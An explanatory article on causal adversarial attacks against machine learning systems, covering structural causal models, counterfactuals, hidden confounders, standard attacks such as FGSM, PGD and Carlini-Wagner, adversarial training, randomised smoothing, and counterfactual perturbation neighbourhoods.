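# Causal attacks on machine learning systems: how they work, how they differ from bounded perturbations, and how to defend against them

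## What are causal models, interventions and hidden confounders?

An adversarial attack on a machine learning system is a deliberate change to its inputs or training data that causes it to make mistakes. The best-known attacks alter one input slightly, for instance by adding a faint pattern to a photograph so that an image classifier mislabels it. They are designed as if the attacker could change each feature of the input independently. In many systems, however, features depend on one another, so changing one alone can produce an impossible input. *Where and How to Attack?* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a credit-scoring model. Changing an applicant's income also changes their debt-to-income ratio, so an attack that alters the income but not the debt or the ratio describes an applicant who cannot exist.

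Causal attacks respect or exploit such dependencies. The term is not settled and covers four different kinds of attack. A propagated perturbation changes some features of one case and lets the effects carry through to its other features. A mechanism change alters the process that produces the data, and so shifts everything the system encounters. A hidden confounder attack makes small changes to an optimiser's inputs that barely affect its objective but worsen the result on a variable the optimiser does not represent. Poisoning of causal learning tampers with the data from which a system learns what causes what. All four definitions require a causal model of the system under attack.

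### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one per variable, that compute each variable from its direct causes and its own noise term. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write the general equation as

X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

where PA_i stands for the direct causes of X_i, U_i for its noise term, and f_i for a deterministic function. All the randomness comes in through the noise terms.

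Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, a paper about the advice people get after an algorithm turns them down, use about the smallest SCM that is still interesting:

income = U1
savings = income + U2

We measure both in thousands of dollars above or below the population average, and let U1 and U2 be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. U2 stands for everything besides income that affects savings, such as rent, illness or habit. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, insists that such noise terms are real factors that the modeller has chosen not to explain. A regression residual, by contrast, is an artefact of the fitting and is uncorrelated with the regressors by construction.

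The equations run in one direction only, from cause to effect. Rewriting the second line as income = savings − U2 is valid algebra, but it doesn't describe how income is determined. The model's graph records the direction. It has a node for each variable, an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no loops. In income → savings, income is the parent and savings the child. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow, because it rules out any direct effect, while an arrow only allows for an effect of some size.

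If a person's net worth equals savings plus inheritance plus noise, then savings and inheritance are both parents of net worth, which makes them co-parents of each other.

### Observing, fixing and shifting

Suppose a bank learns that a customer has savings of 2. Its best guess of her income is 1, because on average half of the excess comes from U1 and half from U2. Now suppose someone adds or removes money until every account in the population holds exactly 2. Average income stays at 0, and a customer's savings are no longer evidence about her income, because the intervention set them.

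The notation for the donor's action is do(savings = 2). As Pearl defines it, the do-operator deletes the equation of the chosen variable, puts a constant in its place and keeps the rest of the model unchanged. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this a hard intervention and note that it cuts the variable off from its causes. They contrast it with an additive intervention, which adds a fixed amount to an equation and leaves the causes in it:

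income = U1 + Δ1
savings = income + U2 + Δ2

The averages alone can hide the difference between the two, so the table also gives the variance of savings.

| Operation | Average income | Average savings | Variance of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Observe savings = 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| do(savings = 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Add 2 to savings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Observe income = 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
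| do(income = 2) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Add 2 to income | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In this model, observing an income of 2 and fixing it at 2 give the same result because nothing else connects the two variables. If something else did, the results would differ.

All of this assumes that one equation can be replaced without disturbing the others. Pearl calls such equations autonomous. Schölkopf and colleagues state the idea as the principle of independent causal mechanisms, where a mechanism is the equation or probability table that produces one variable from its direct causes. The principle says that mechanisms neither influence one another nor carry information about one another, though the variables themselves may still be dependent, as income and savings are. They illustrate this with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different spreads of altitude, so their joint records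 of altitude and temperature differ, but the physics that turns altitude into temperature should be nearly the same in both. Splitting the same data the other way, into a distribution of temperatures and a rule for guessing altitude from temperature, gives no such stable part.

The same happens with income and savings. If the variance of incomes triples, average savings at any given income don't change, but the best guess of income for someone with savings of 2 rises from 1 to 1.5. Schölkopf and colleagues also hypothesize that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. This has to be tested for each system. For example, a tax cut that raises incomes may also change how people save, in which case a model that treats the tax cut as an intervention on income alone will predict badly.

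### Counterfactuals

The interventions described so far apply to a population, whereas a counterfactual describes the values that one case would have had under an intervention, with its noise terms unchanged. For example, we might ask how much a man with an income of 3 and savings of 1 would have saved if his income had been 5.

1. Abduction: recover his noise terms from what is known about him. U1 = 3, and U2 = 1 − 3 = −2.
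2. Action: replace the equation for income with income = 5.
3. Prediction: run the altered model with his own noise terms. Savings = 5 + (−2) = 3.

The population average under do(income = 5) is 5. He ends up at 3 because the intervention doesn't change his other circumstances, which put him 2 below that average.

The method also shows how hard and additive interventions part ways when two features move together. Fix his income and his savings each at one more than their present value, and he has 4 and 2. Add 1 to both equations instead, and he has 4 and 3, since the extra income flows into savings on top of the direct shift. (That additional unit changes the shape of the region an attacker can reach, which is where causal attacks and bounded perturbations begin to differ.)

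Abduction works backwards through the equations to recover the noise terms, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that a person's features determine these terms uniquely, as they do in this model. Abduction also requires the right equations, which experiments alone cannot establish. Suppose a rival model flips the sign of U2 for everyone with below-average income. Because U2 is symmetric around zero, the rival produces exactly the same data as the original, and the same results under every intervention on income or savings. But if the man above had had an income of −1, his savings would have been −3 under the original model and 1 under the rival. More generally, Schölkopf and colleagues note that many different equations can represent the same conditional distribution. Attacks on individual cases that are built from counterfactuals, like those of Cai and colleagues, therefore depend on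 which equations are assumed.

### Hidden confounders

A hidden confounder is an unobserved common cause of two or more variables in the model. *Can Linear Programs Have Adversarial Examples?* (Zečević, Dhami and Kersting, 2021) illustrates this with vaccine allocation. A planner has data on people's health and their vaccine priority, and poor health raises priority. Wealth affects both, but the data don't include it, and the planner may not suspect that it is missing.

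To see what a missing variable does to the numbers, let family wealth W, again with mean 0 and variance 1, feed into both equations of the running example:

income = W + U1
savings = income + W + U2

People with an income of 2 now have average savings of 3, but if we fix everyone's income at 2, average savings are only 2. An analyst who doesn't know about W fits a line with a slope of 1.5 and predicts that a pay rise of two thousand dollars will increase savings by three thousand. In fact, each extra dollar of income still increases savings by one dollar. As Pearl observes, correlated noise terms make it harder to estimate a causal effect from observational data, but they do not change the effect.

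Zečević and colleagues state causal sufficiency as the condition that a model has no hidden confounders. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state it as mutual independence of the noise terms. The two versions are related because, as Schölkopf and colleagues reason, if the noise terms of two variables depend on each other, the dependence must come from a further variable that the model has left out. According to Pearl, statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding, so modellers usually argue for causal sufficiency from knowledge of the system.

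### What a predictor uses

Most machine learning systems predict, and a good predictor has little reason to care which way the arrows point. The relevant notion is the Markov blanket of a variable, the set made up of its parents, its children and its co-parents. Whoever knows the values in the blanket learns nothing more about the variable from the rest of the model. Cai and colleagues put this as a proposition about a target y and the other variables x:

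p(y | x) = p(y | Markov blanket of y)

A model trained to minimise average error, with enough data and flexibility, approximates the left-hand side. It therefore comes to rely on the whole blanket. (With little data, or a poorly chosen class of functions, variables outside the blanket can help as well.)

Suppose the bank wants to estimate savings and knows each customer's income, inheritance and net worth. Go back to the model without family wealth, and let

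savings = income + U2
net worth = savings + inheritance + U3

with inheritance independent of income and all noise variances equal to 1. This is the linear model of Cai and colleagues with household names for its variables and every coefficient set to 1. The least-squares estimate comes out as

½ income + ½ net worth − ½ inheritance

Its mean squared error is ½. An estimate from income alone, the only cause of savings that the bank observes, has a mean squared error of 1, so training to minimize average error will always result in the first estimate.

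Inheritance gets a weight because the model also uses net worth, even though inheritance neither affects savings nor correlates with them. A high net worth suggests high savings, but less so if a large inheritance already accounts for it. Pearl gives a similar example with two coin tosses. The tosses are independent, but they become dependent once we know that at least one came up tails, because a head on one then guarantees a tail on the other.

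With general coefficients the pattern gets starker. Let savings = a·income + U2 and net worth = c·savings + b·inheritance + U3, and write v2 and v3 for the variances of U2 and U3. The formula of Cai and colleagues gives these weights:

- income: a·v3 / (v3 + c²·v2)
- net worth: c·v2 / (v3 + c²·v2)
- inheritance: −b·c·v2 / (v3 + c²·v2)

As v3 shrinks, net worth tracks savings more closely, and the weight on income, the cause of savings, falls towards zero. The accurate predictor then relies on net worth, an effect of savings, so anyone who can change net worth on paper without changing savings can change the prediction. Cai and colleagues regard the weights (a, 0, 0), which use only income, as the most robust choice.

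### Why data seldom settle the graph

So far we have assumed that the graph is known. Recovering it from observational data is much harder. Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks might cause births, births might attract storks, or economic development might affect both. Without further assumptions, all three models can produce the same observational data.

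The income and savings model has this problem. In a reversed model, savings is drawn first, from a normal distribution with variance 2, and income is half of savings plus independent noise with variance ½. The joint distribution is identical to the original one, so data from more customers would not distinguish the two models. But in the reversed model, do(savings = 2) raises average income to 1, while in the original it stays at 0. More generally, Pearl argues that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational studies cannot test.

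With three or more variables, the data narrow down the possible graphs. For example, savings and inheritance are independent but become dependent among people with the same net worth. If there are no hidden confounders and the independence is not a coincidence, the arrows from both must point to net worth. The second condition, called faithfulness, requires every independence in the data to reflect the structure of the graph rather than two effects that happen to cancel, as when a pay rise adds to savings directly and reduces them by the same amount through higher spending. Even under these conditions, independence tests usually leave several graphs that fit equally well. X1 → X2 → X3 and its reverse, for example, imply the same independences. The tests are also unreliable on finite samples, especially for continuous variables in many dimensions.

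Restricting the form of the equations can identify which variable is the cause. If the effect equals some function of the cause plus independent noise, then in general no model of that form fits in the opposite direction. The notable exception is a linear function with normal noise, so this method can't determine the direction in the income and savings example. Schölkopf and colleagues also point to data from several environments. If incomes differ between two regions but the savings rule does not, the unchanged rule indicates the causal direction. Each of these methods relies on some property of the data, which an attacker with access to the data may be able to fake.

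## How are adversarial perturbations normally defined and applied?

The standard definition of an adversarial attack involves no graph and no structural equations. It needs a trained model f, an input x with its correct label y, and a loss L, a number that rises as the model puts less probability on the correct label. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, a paper on attacks against tabular data, write the attacker's problem in its usual form:

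maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖p is the size of the change under some norm, and ε is the attacker's budget. Any δ that stays within the budget is a bounded perturbation.

### Norms, access and targets

The norm determines which changes count as small. Most attacks use one of three:

- l∞, the largest change to any single feature
- l2, the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared components
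- l0, the number of features that change at all, however far they move

The choice of norm strongly affects which perturbations are allowed. CIFAR-10, a very common test bed, consists of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The usual l∞ budget of 8/255 lets every number change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Changing all of them by that much gives a perturbation of l2 length 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 budget of 0.5. But that l2 budget allows a single number to change by half its range, which the l∞ budget forbids.

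A defence designed for one norm can therefore leave a model vulnerable to attacks under other norms. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports an l0 attack that changes only 50 pixels of a photograph from ImageNet, a dataset of larger images. Two networks trained to withstand l∞ attacks had accuracies of 7.4% and 7.8% under this attack, measured on the same 500 images used to tune it.

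Attackers also differ in what they know. White-box attackers know the model's parameters and defences, so they can compute how the loss responds to each feature. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, regard this as the most stringent condition for testing a model. Black-box attackers see only the model's outputs. They can query the model many times and keep the changes that help, or they can build the attack on a model of their own, since such attacks often work on other models too. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) report in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, in experiments on handwritten digits, a network misclassified 40.9% of the examples built to fool a different one.

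An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to make it output a particular one, such as "45 mph" for a stop sign. The formula above describes an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss on the desired label.

### A linear example

Suppose a fraud detector flags a payment when its score is above zero. The score is a constant plus the sum of three features weighted by 1, −2 and 0.5. A fraudster's payment scores 0.3, and the fraudster has a perturbation budget of 0.1.

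Under the l∞ norm, each feature can move by the full 0.1. The fraudster lowers the score most by moving each one against the sign of its weight, which reduces the score by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.35. The payment now scores −0.05 and gets through. Under the l2 norm, the 0.1 limit applies to the three changes combined, and the fraudster lowers the score most by making the size of each change proportional to the size of its weight. The score then drops by 0.1 × √(1 + 4 + 0.25), or about 0.23, and the payment stays flagged.

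| Norm | Best change within a budget of 0.1 | New score | Budget needed to reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | −0.05 | 0.086 |
| l2 | (−0.044, +0.087, −0.022) | 0.07 | 0.131 |

An l0 budget of one feature would also be enough, since it does not limit how far that feature can move. Raising the second feature by more than 0.15 brings the score below zero.

In general, the most an l∞ perturbation of size ε can shift a linear score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why adversarial examples exist. The sum grows with the number of features, while the largest change to any one feature stays at ε. If the detector's three weights were repeated a thousand times, an l∞ budget of 0.1 could move the score by 350, while an l2 budget of 0.1 could move it by about 7. They hypothesized that neural networks behave linearly enough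 to be vulnerable in the same way.

### One gradient step, or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues applies the linear solution to a model that isn't linear:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the slope of the loss in each feature.
2. Keep only the sign of each slope.
3. Multiply the signs by ε and add the result to the input.

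For the fraud detector, this gives exactly the l∞ change in the table. For a neural network it is an approximation, but an effective one. In 2014 tests with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.25, a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A neural network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its errors.

The slope at the starting point may be a poor guide to the loss further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the l∞ version:

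1. Start from a random δ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add a step of size α in the direction of its signs.
4. Clip every component of δ that has left the range from −ε to ε back to the nearest end of it. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

If PGD starts from zero on the fraud detector with α = 0.04, each feature has moved by 0.04 after one step and 0.08 after two. The third step would bring the total to 0.12, but the projection cuts it to 0.1. PGD ends at the same perturbation as FGSM because the slopes of a linear score are constant. A neural network's slopes change with the input, so the two methods can produce different perturbations. For an l2 budget, the projection shortens the whole vector δ instead of clipping each component separately.

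PGD can get stuck in a local maximum, and its success depends on the step size, which a later version called Auto-PGD adjusts automatically. Both methods maximise the loss, which is only a proxy for a wrong answer, so they can select an image that fails to fool the model over one that succeeds. Liu and colleagues show this with two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image, made with the same perturbation budget. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30% and the runner-up 20%, so the attack has failed, with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the correct class has 35% but a wrong class has 57%, so the attack has succeeded, with a lower loss of 1.057.

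### The attack of Carlini and Wagner

Carlini and Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), avoids this by comparing the classes directly. It also reverses the question: instead of fixing a budget and maximising the damage, it looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t. *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) writes out the l2 version, in which x′ is the altered image:

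minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · g(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

g(x′) = max(largest Z_i(x′) with i ≠ t, minus Z_t(x′), −κ)

The Z values are logits, the raw scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. While another class has a higher logit than the target, g is positive, and reducing it changes the image to raise the target's logit relative to the others. Once the target's logit is the highest by a margin of κ, g stops falling and the attack can only reduce the distance. A larger κ therefore produces more confident mistakes.

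The tanh term keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 without imposing hard limits, which standard optimisers don't handle well. The attack searches over w, which can be any number, and the formula turns every w into a valid pixel value. If the constant c is too small, the optimiser barely changes the image and the attack fails, but a c that is too large makes the change bigger than necessary. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes how the attack chooses c by binary search.

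On the fraud detector, an ideal minimum-norm attack would return a change of length 0.131, the last entry in the table. The attack therefore succeeds with any l2 budget above 0.131 and fails with any smaller one. Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack made an undefended CIFAR-10 network output a randomly chosen label every time, with an average change of 0.33, well below the now-usual budget of 0.5. Their l0 attack changed 13 pixels on average, compared with 58 for the best earlier method they tested.

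### Adversarial training

The most common defence is to train on attacked inputs. The defender chooses the parameters θ to solve

minimise over θ: the average over the data of [ maximum over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In practice, each training step perturbs a batch of examples to increase the current model's loss, then updates the parameters on the perturbed examples. The worst δ changes whenever the parameters do, so it isn't obvious that this reduces the worst-case loss. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), justify it with Danskin's theorem, which implies that for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient at the worst δ gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss.

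For logistic regression, the inner maximum has an exact solution, which shows what adversarial training does. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that it subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute weights from each example's margin, the amount by which its score is on the correct side of zero. The fraudulent payment's margin becomes 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05, so training treats it as a mistake even though the detector flags it correctly. Halving all the weights and the constant would halve both numbers and leave the margin negative. Training has to move weight away from features that help an attacker more than they help the detector.

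In the 2014 digit experiments, training on a mixture of clean and FGSM examples cut the error rate on FGSM attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 now uses ten PGD steps per example, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness on any particular input. Danskin's theorem requires the true worst-case δ, which ten PGD steps only approximate. A better search may still find a perturbation that fools the trained model, and the model was not trained on changes outside the budget.

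### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does offer a guarantee. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, cites the 2019 work of Cohen and colleagues as an example of a defence with provable guarantees. The defender adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most frequent class. If that class wins on a fraction p of noisy copies, and p is above one half, then no change with an l2 length below

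R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so it turns a probability of 0.84 into 1 and one of 0.98 into about 2. The reason is that a small δ moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the winning class can't lose much of its share.

For the fraud detector with σ = 0.1, the noise changes the score with a standard deviation of 0.229, so about 90% of noisy copies still score above zero. The formula gives R = 0.1 × 1.31 = 0.131. This is the exact distance to the decision boundary because the detector's boundary is flat, which is the worst case the theorem allows for. For a neural network with a curved boundary, the true safe distance can be larger than R.

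The guarantee covers only the stability of the prediction, which may still be wrong. The defender has to estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and every prediction requires many runs of the model. The guarantee is also weak when converted to other norms. On a CIFAR-10 image, an l2 radius of 0.5 covers every l∞ change up to only about 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. More noise could enlarge the radius, but it also makes the image harder to classify.

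### Where the benchmarks stand

Defences without a proof of robustness are usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of cases a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A weak attack can overstate robustness, so RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks: two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and a black-box attack that needs no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. The result is still an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, since another attack might succeed where these fail.

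*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the highest robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at an l∞ budget of 8/255 was 75.28%. The same model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. All 98 defended models averaged 53.4% robust accuracy. Progress on this leaderboard seems to have slowed, and its newest entry dates from 2024.

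It is also somewhat unclear which model ranks first. The 75.28% comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which took an existing model with 73.71% and added a step that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 73.71% model, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained, as number one. The step added in *MeanSparse* makes the gradient zero for values close to the average, which Amini and colleagues mention as an obstacle to training. This also hinders gradient-based attacks, so some of the gain could come from attacks that stall when a better search would have succeeded. The gradient-free part of AutoAttack guards against this to some extent. About 74% to 75% is a fair reading of the top of the leaderboard.

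*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63%, for a model with random components. That result comes from a variant of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws, so it shouldn't be ranked with the others.

### What the definition assumes

The bounded-perturbation problem is appealing in large part because it has a clear answer for any given model and budget. Applying that answer to real attackers requires four assumptions.

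The constraint ‖δ‖p ≤ ε allows any combination of changes within the limit, as though the attacker could set each feature independently. An attacker can do this when editing an image file but usually can't with tabular data, as in the credit-scoring example. The l∞ attack on the fraud detector moved each of three features in whichever direction helped the attack, with no check that a real payment could have all three values.

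The standard definition also assumes that the correct label y stays the same. *Structural causal models reveal confounder bias in linear program modelling* (Zečević, Dhami and Kersting, 2024) gives an example in which a network calls a slightly altered photograph of a dog a washing machine, while a person still sees the dog. This assumption can fail even at the standard budget. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack defeated their best model. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the images, and 727 no longer fit their original label. Some had become unrecognisable, and others clearly showed an object of a different class.

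Human accuracy under this attack is about 90% if people would classify all the remaining test images correctly, which the study assumed but did not test. The team's projections for ever larger models and datasets level off near the same figure. The human result comes from a small sample of three colleagues, but it suggests that 100% is the wrong target. Excluding the 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

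A third assumption is that people won't notice a change if the distance is small. Goodfellow and colleagues originally argued that a classifier shouldn't react to differences below 1/255 because an ordinary digital image can't record them. A budget of 8/255 is well above that threshold, so its justification depends instead on what people see.

Tabular data has no similar standard, and the result can depend on the units. Suppose the fraud detector's second feature is recorded in hundreds of dollars instead of thousands. Its values become ten times larger, its weight shrinks from −2 to −0.2, and every payment keeps its score. But the largest score shift possible with an l∞ budget of 0.1 falls from 0.35 to 0.17, so the attack that worked before now fails. Analysts usually rescale features to a common spread, which makes the result reproducible but doesn't show which changes a fraud investigator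 would notice.

Finally, the attack alters one example at a time, after the data have been generated. It doesn't change the mechanisms that produced the example, the distribution of all other examples or the training data, so robust accuracy gives no information about an attacker who interferes with any of these. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* that fixed norms and budgets reveal little about unanticipated conditions. They propose a score that requires no attack and measures how closely the regions of an image that most affect a model's output match the image's visible structure. But they test this score by how well it reproduces rankings from PGD and AutoAttack, so it still depends on the standard definition.

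### Attacks that relax the assumptions

Unrestricted attacks don't limit the size of the perturbation. They require only that people would still give the input its original label. The attacker might rotate an object, recolour it or cover part of it. Defences against one kind of change protect unevenly against others. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning made image networks more reliable when the structure of a picture changed but not when its colours did.

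Physical attacks alter the object itself rather than its digital image, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign. The sticker can be large and plainly visible, as long as passers-by take it for graffiti. Light, distance and viewing angle all affect the picture, so the attacker cannot control each pixel and usually optimises the sticker over many simulated views.

Attacks on tabular data keep the perturbation budget and add constraints on which records are possible. Zhou and colleagues sort earlier methods by where the constraints come from. Some researchers write them by hand, and others extract rules automatically from the data or train a generative model to recognise plausible records. Handwritten rules include only the constraints someone thought of, and automatic extraction keeps only the few rules that hold with high confidence. Generative models capture more of the constraints,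 but they learn which values tend to occur together, not which values determine others.

That last gap remains even with perfect constraints. If a forger raises the income on a credit application, they can make the record valid again by lowering the debt-to-income ratio or by raising the debt to match. A rule that checks the arithmetic accepts either change. In reality, a pay rise lowers the ratio without creating debt, so an attacker has to follow the causal links between features to tell which change is realistic.

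## How does a causal attack differ from a bounded perturbation?

In a propagated perturbation, the attacker follows the causal links from one change to its effects. For example, a forger who claims a pay rise also enters the savings that the rise would have produced. CADE, the attack of Cai and colleagues, broadly works this way. A mechanism change affects a whole population. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska, 2021) gives the example of an insurer that offers a discount to drivers who have taken a class, which leads risk-seeking drivers to enrol. Zečević and colleagues describe a hidden confounder attack on a vaccination plan, in which small changes to the planner's numbers send more doses to the wealthy, although the plan doesn't mention wealth. An attacker can also poison causal learning, sometimes just by multiplying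 one column of a dataset by a constant. *Tearing Apart NOTEARS* (2022) uses this method to steer a graph-learning method towards a graph chosen in advance.

| | Bounded perturbation | Propagated perturbation | Mechanism change | Hidden confounder attack | Poisoning of causal learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Features of one input | Features of one case, plus their effects | The process that produces the data | The numbers given to an optimiser | The data from which a system learns causes |
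| What limits its size | A norm on the change | A norm on the shifts, or a list of features the attacker can alter | A list of mechanisms that can change | Closeness to the original numbers and objective | The share of the data the attacker controls |
| Do effects spread? | No | Yes, to every feature downstream | Yes, to all later cases | Yes, to a variable outside the optimiser's model | Yes, to every conclusion drawn from the data |
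| Can the true label change? | The definition assumes not | Yes, if the attack alters a cause of the label | Yes | There is no label, but real outcomes change | Usually not, but the estimated effect does |
| What the attacker must know | The model, or its outputs | The causal equations as well | The decision rule and the causal model | The missing variable and its links to the inputs | The learning method and some of the data |
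| Can inspecting one input reveal it? | Sometimes, if features contradict each other | Rarely | No | Not without data on the missing variable | Rarely |

The limits on size are not comparable across the columns. In Wang and colleagues' approach, the analyst names the mechanisms that could change, and each can then take any form. They don't measure how far a mechanism moves from the original. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) considers data pooled from hospitals, registries or brokers, and limits the attacker to what a contributor could realistically alter. In *Tearing Apart NOTEARS*, the attacker has full control of the data, so there is no limit on the size of the changes.

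The true label needs more care in a causal attack than in a bounded one, because changing an input can also change the outcome being predicted. Suppose a bank predicts whether applicants will repay. If an applicant gets a real pay rise and the bank now approves the loan, the bank has made no mistake, because the rise made repayment more likely. Cai and colleagues therefore forbid their attacker from changing the target or its direct causes. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses the same asymmetry between causes and effects as a training rule for image models. Intervening on an effect should leave the model's prediction of the cause unchanged, while intervening on the cause should change its prediction of the effect.

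### Counterfactual neighbourhoods

Propagated perturbations are close enough to bounded ones for an exact comparison. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replace the usual ball around an input x with a counterfactual neighbourhood:

B(x) = { CF(x, Δ) : ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε }

CF(x, Δ) is the counterfactual for x under an intervention that adds one component of Δ to each equation. The budget ε limits the attacker's shifts, but not the changes they cause in other features. If no feature affects any other, CF(x, Δ) is x + Δ and the neighbourhood is the ordinary ball.

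In the income and savings model, a shift of Δ1 to income and Δ2 to savings changes the record by

change in income = Δ1
change in savings = Δ1 + Δ2

Under the l2 norm, the possible shifts fill a circle of radius ε, and the resulting records fill an ellipse with semi-axes of 1.618ε and 0.618ε. The factors 1.618 and 0.618 are the singular values of the matrix that turns shifts into changes, which are the most and the least it can stretch a vector. The record moves furthest when the attacker shifts income up by 0.85ε and savings up by 0.53ε, because the extra income also raises savings, for a total increase of 1.38ε. If the attacker instead shifts income up by 0.53ε and savings down by 0.85ε, the extra income offsets part of the drop in savings, and the record moves by only 0.62ε.

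The ellipse has the same area as the circle, so the causal attacker can reach a different set of records but not a larger one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that the records in the ellipse are more plausible, because people with higher incomes tend to have higher savings too.

Now consider two linear classifiers. One adds income and savings, and the other subtracts savings from income.

| Weights on income and savings | Change in score | Largest bounded shift | Largest causal shift |
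|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2Δ1 + Δ2 | 1.414ε | 2.236ε |
| (1, −1) | −Δ2 | 1.414ε | ε |

The third column is the same for both because the two weight vectors have the same length. The causal shifts differ because a rise in income also raises savings, so it counts twice in the sum but cancels out of the difference.

Robustness to bounded perturbations does not imply robustness to propagated ones at the same budget, nor the reverse. Suppose ε is one thousand dollars. An applicant who clears the first classifier's threshold by 2 is safe from every bounded perturbation, but a propagated perturbation can lower the score by 2.236 and get the application rejected. With the second classifier, an applicant who clears the threshold by 1.2 is safe from propagated perturbations but vulnerable to a bounded one.

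Defending against larger bounded perturbations can also cover the causal attack. The ellipse fits inside a circle of radius 1.618ε, so a classifier that withstands bounded perturbations of that size also withstands propagated perturbations of size ε. This becomes wasteful when effects pass through many features. In a chain of ten variables, each equal to the one before it plus noise, the ellipsoid's longest semi-axis is about 6.7ε and its shortest about 0.51ε. A defender who covers the whole neighbourhood with a ball then mostly guards against records that the causal attacker can't reach.

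When the equations are nonlinear, the shape of the neighbourhood also varies from person to person. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which the second feature is the square of the first plus noise. A small neighbourhood is nearly a circle where the first feature is 0. Where it is 2, the squared term has a slope of 4, and the neighbourhood is a thin ellipse with semi-axes of about 4.24ε and 0.24ε.

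The ellipse depends on the interventions being additive. If the attacker instead fixes income and savings at chosen values, the savings equation no longer applies and the ellipse becomes a circle again. A bounded perturbation is therefore equivalent to a hard intervention on every feature at once. The right description depends on what the attacker can control. Someone who edits a database can overwrite every field, but someone who gets a second job can't stop the extra pay from affecting their savings.

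### Categories and protected attributes

Small additive shifts make sense for income but not for sex or marital status. Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) extend the neighbourhood to such attributes in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*. They replace every feature in a record with its noise term, except for sensitive attributes, which keep their observed values. They then measure distances between the resulting records, and changing a sensitive attribute adds nothing to the distance.

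Suppose employers pay members of one group two thousand dollars more:

income = 2 · group + U1
savings = income + U2

A man in the favoured group (group = 1) has an income of 3 and savings of 1, so U1 = 1 and U2 = −2. If he had belonged to the other group, his income would have been 1 and his savings −1. Ehyaei and colleagues call this record his counterfactual twin. Changing his group uses none of the budget, so his neighbourhood consists of two ellipses, one around each record. With a budget of zero, it contains only the two records.

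For a categorical feature that isn't protected, such as marital status, the analyst sets a distance between the values, and changing the value uses up part of the budget. If the budget is 0.5 and the distance is 0.3, the attacker has √(0.25 − 0.09) = 0.4 left for the continuous features. With a budget below 0.3, the attacker can't change the category.

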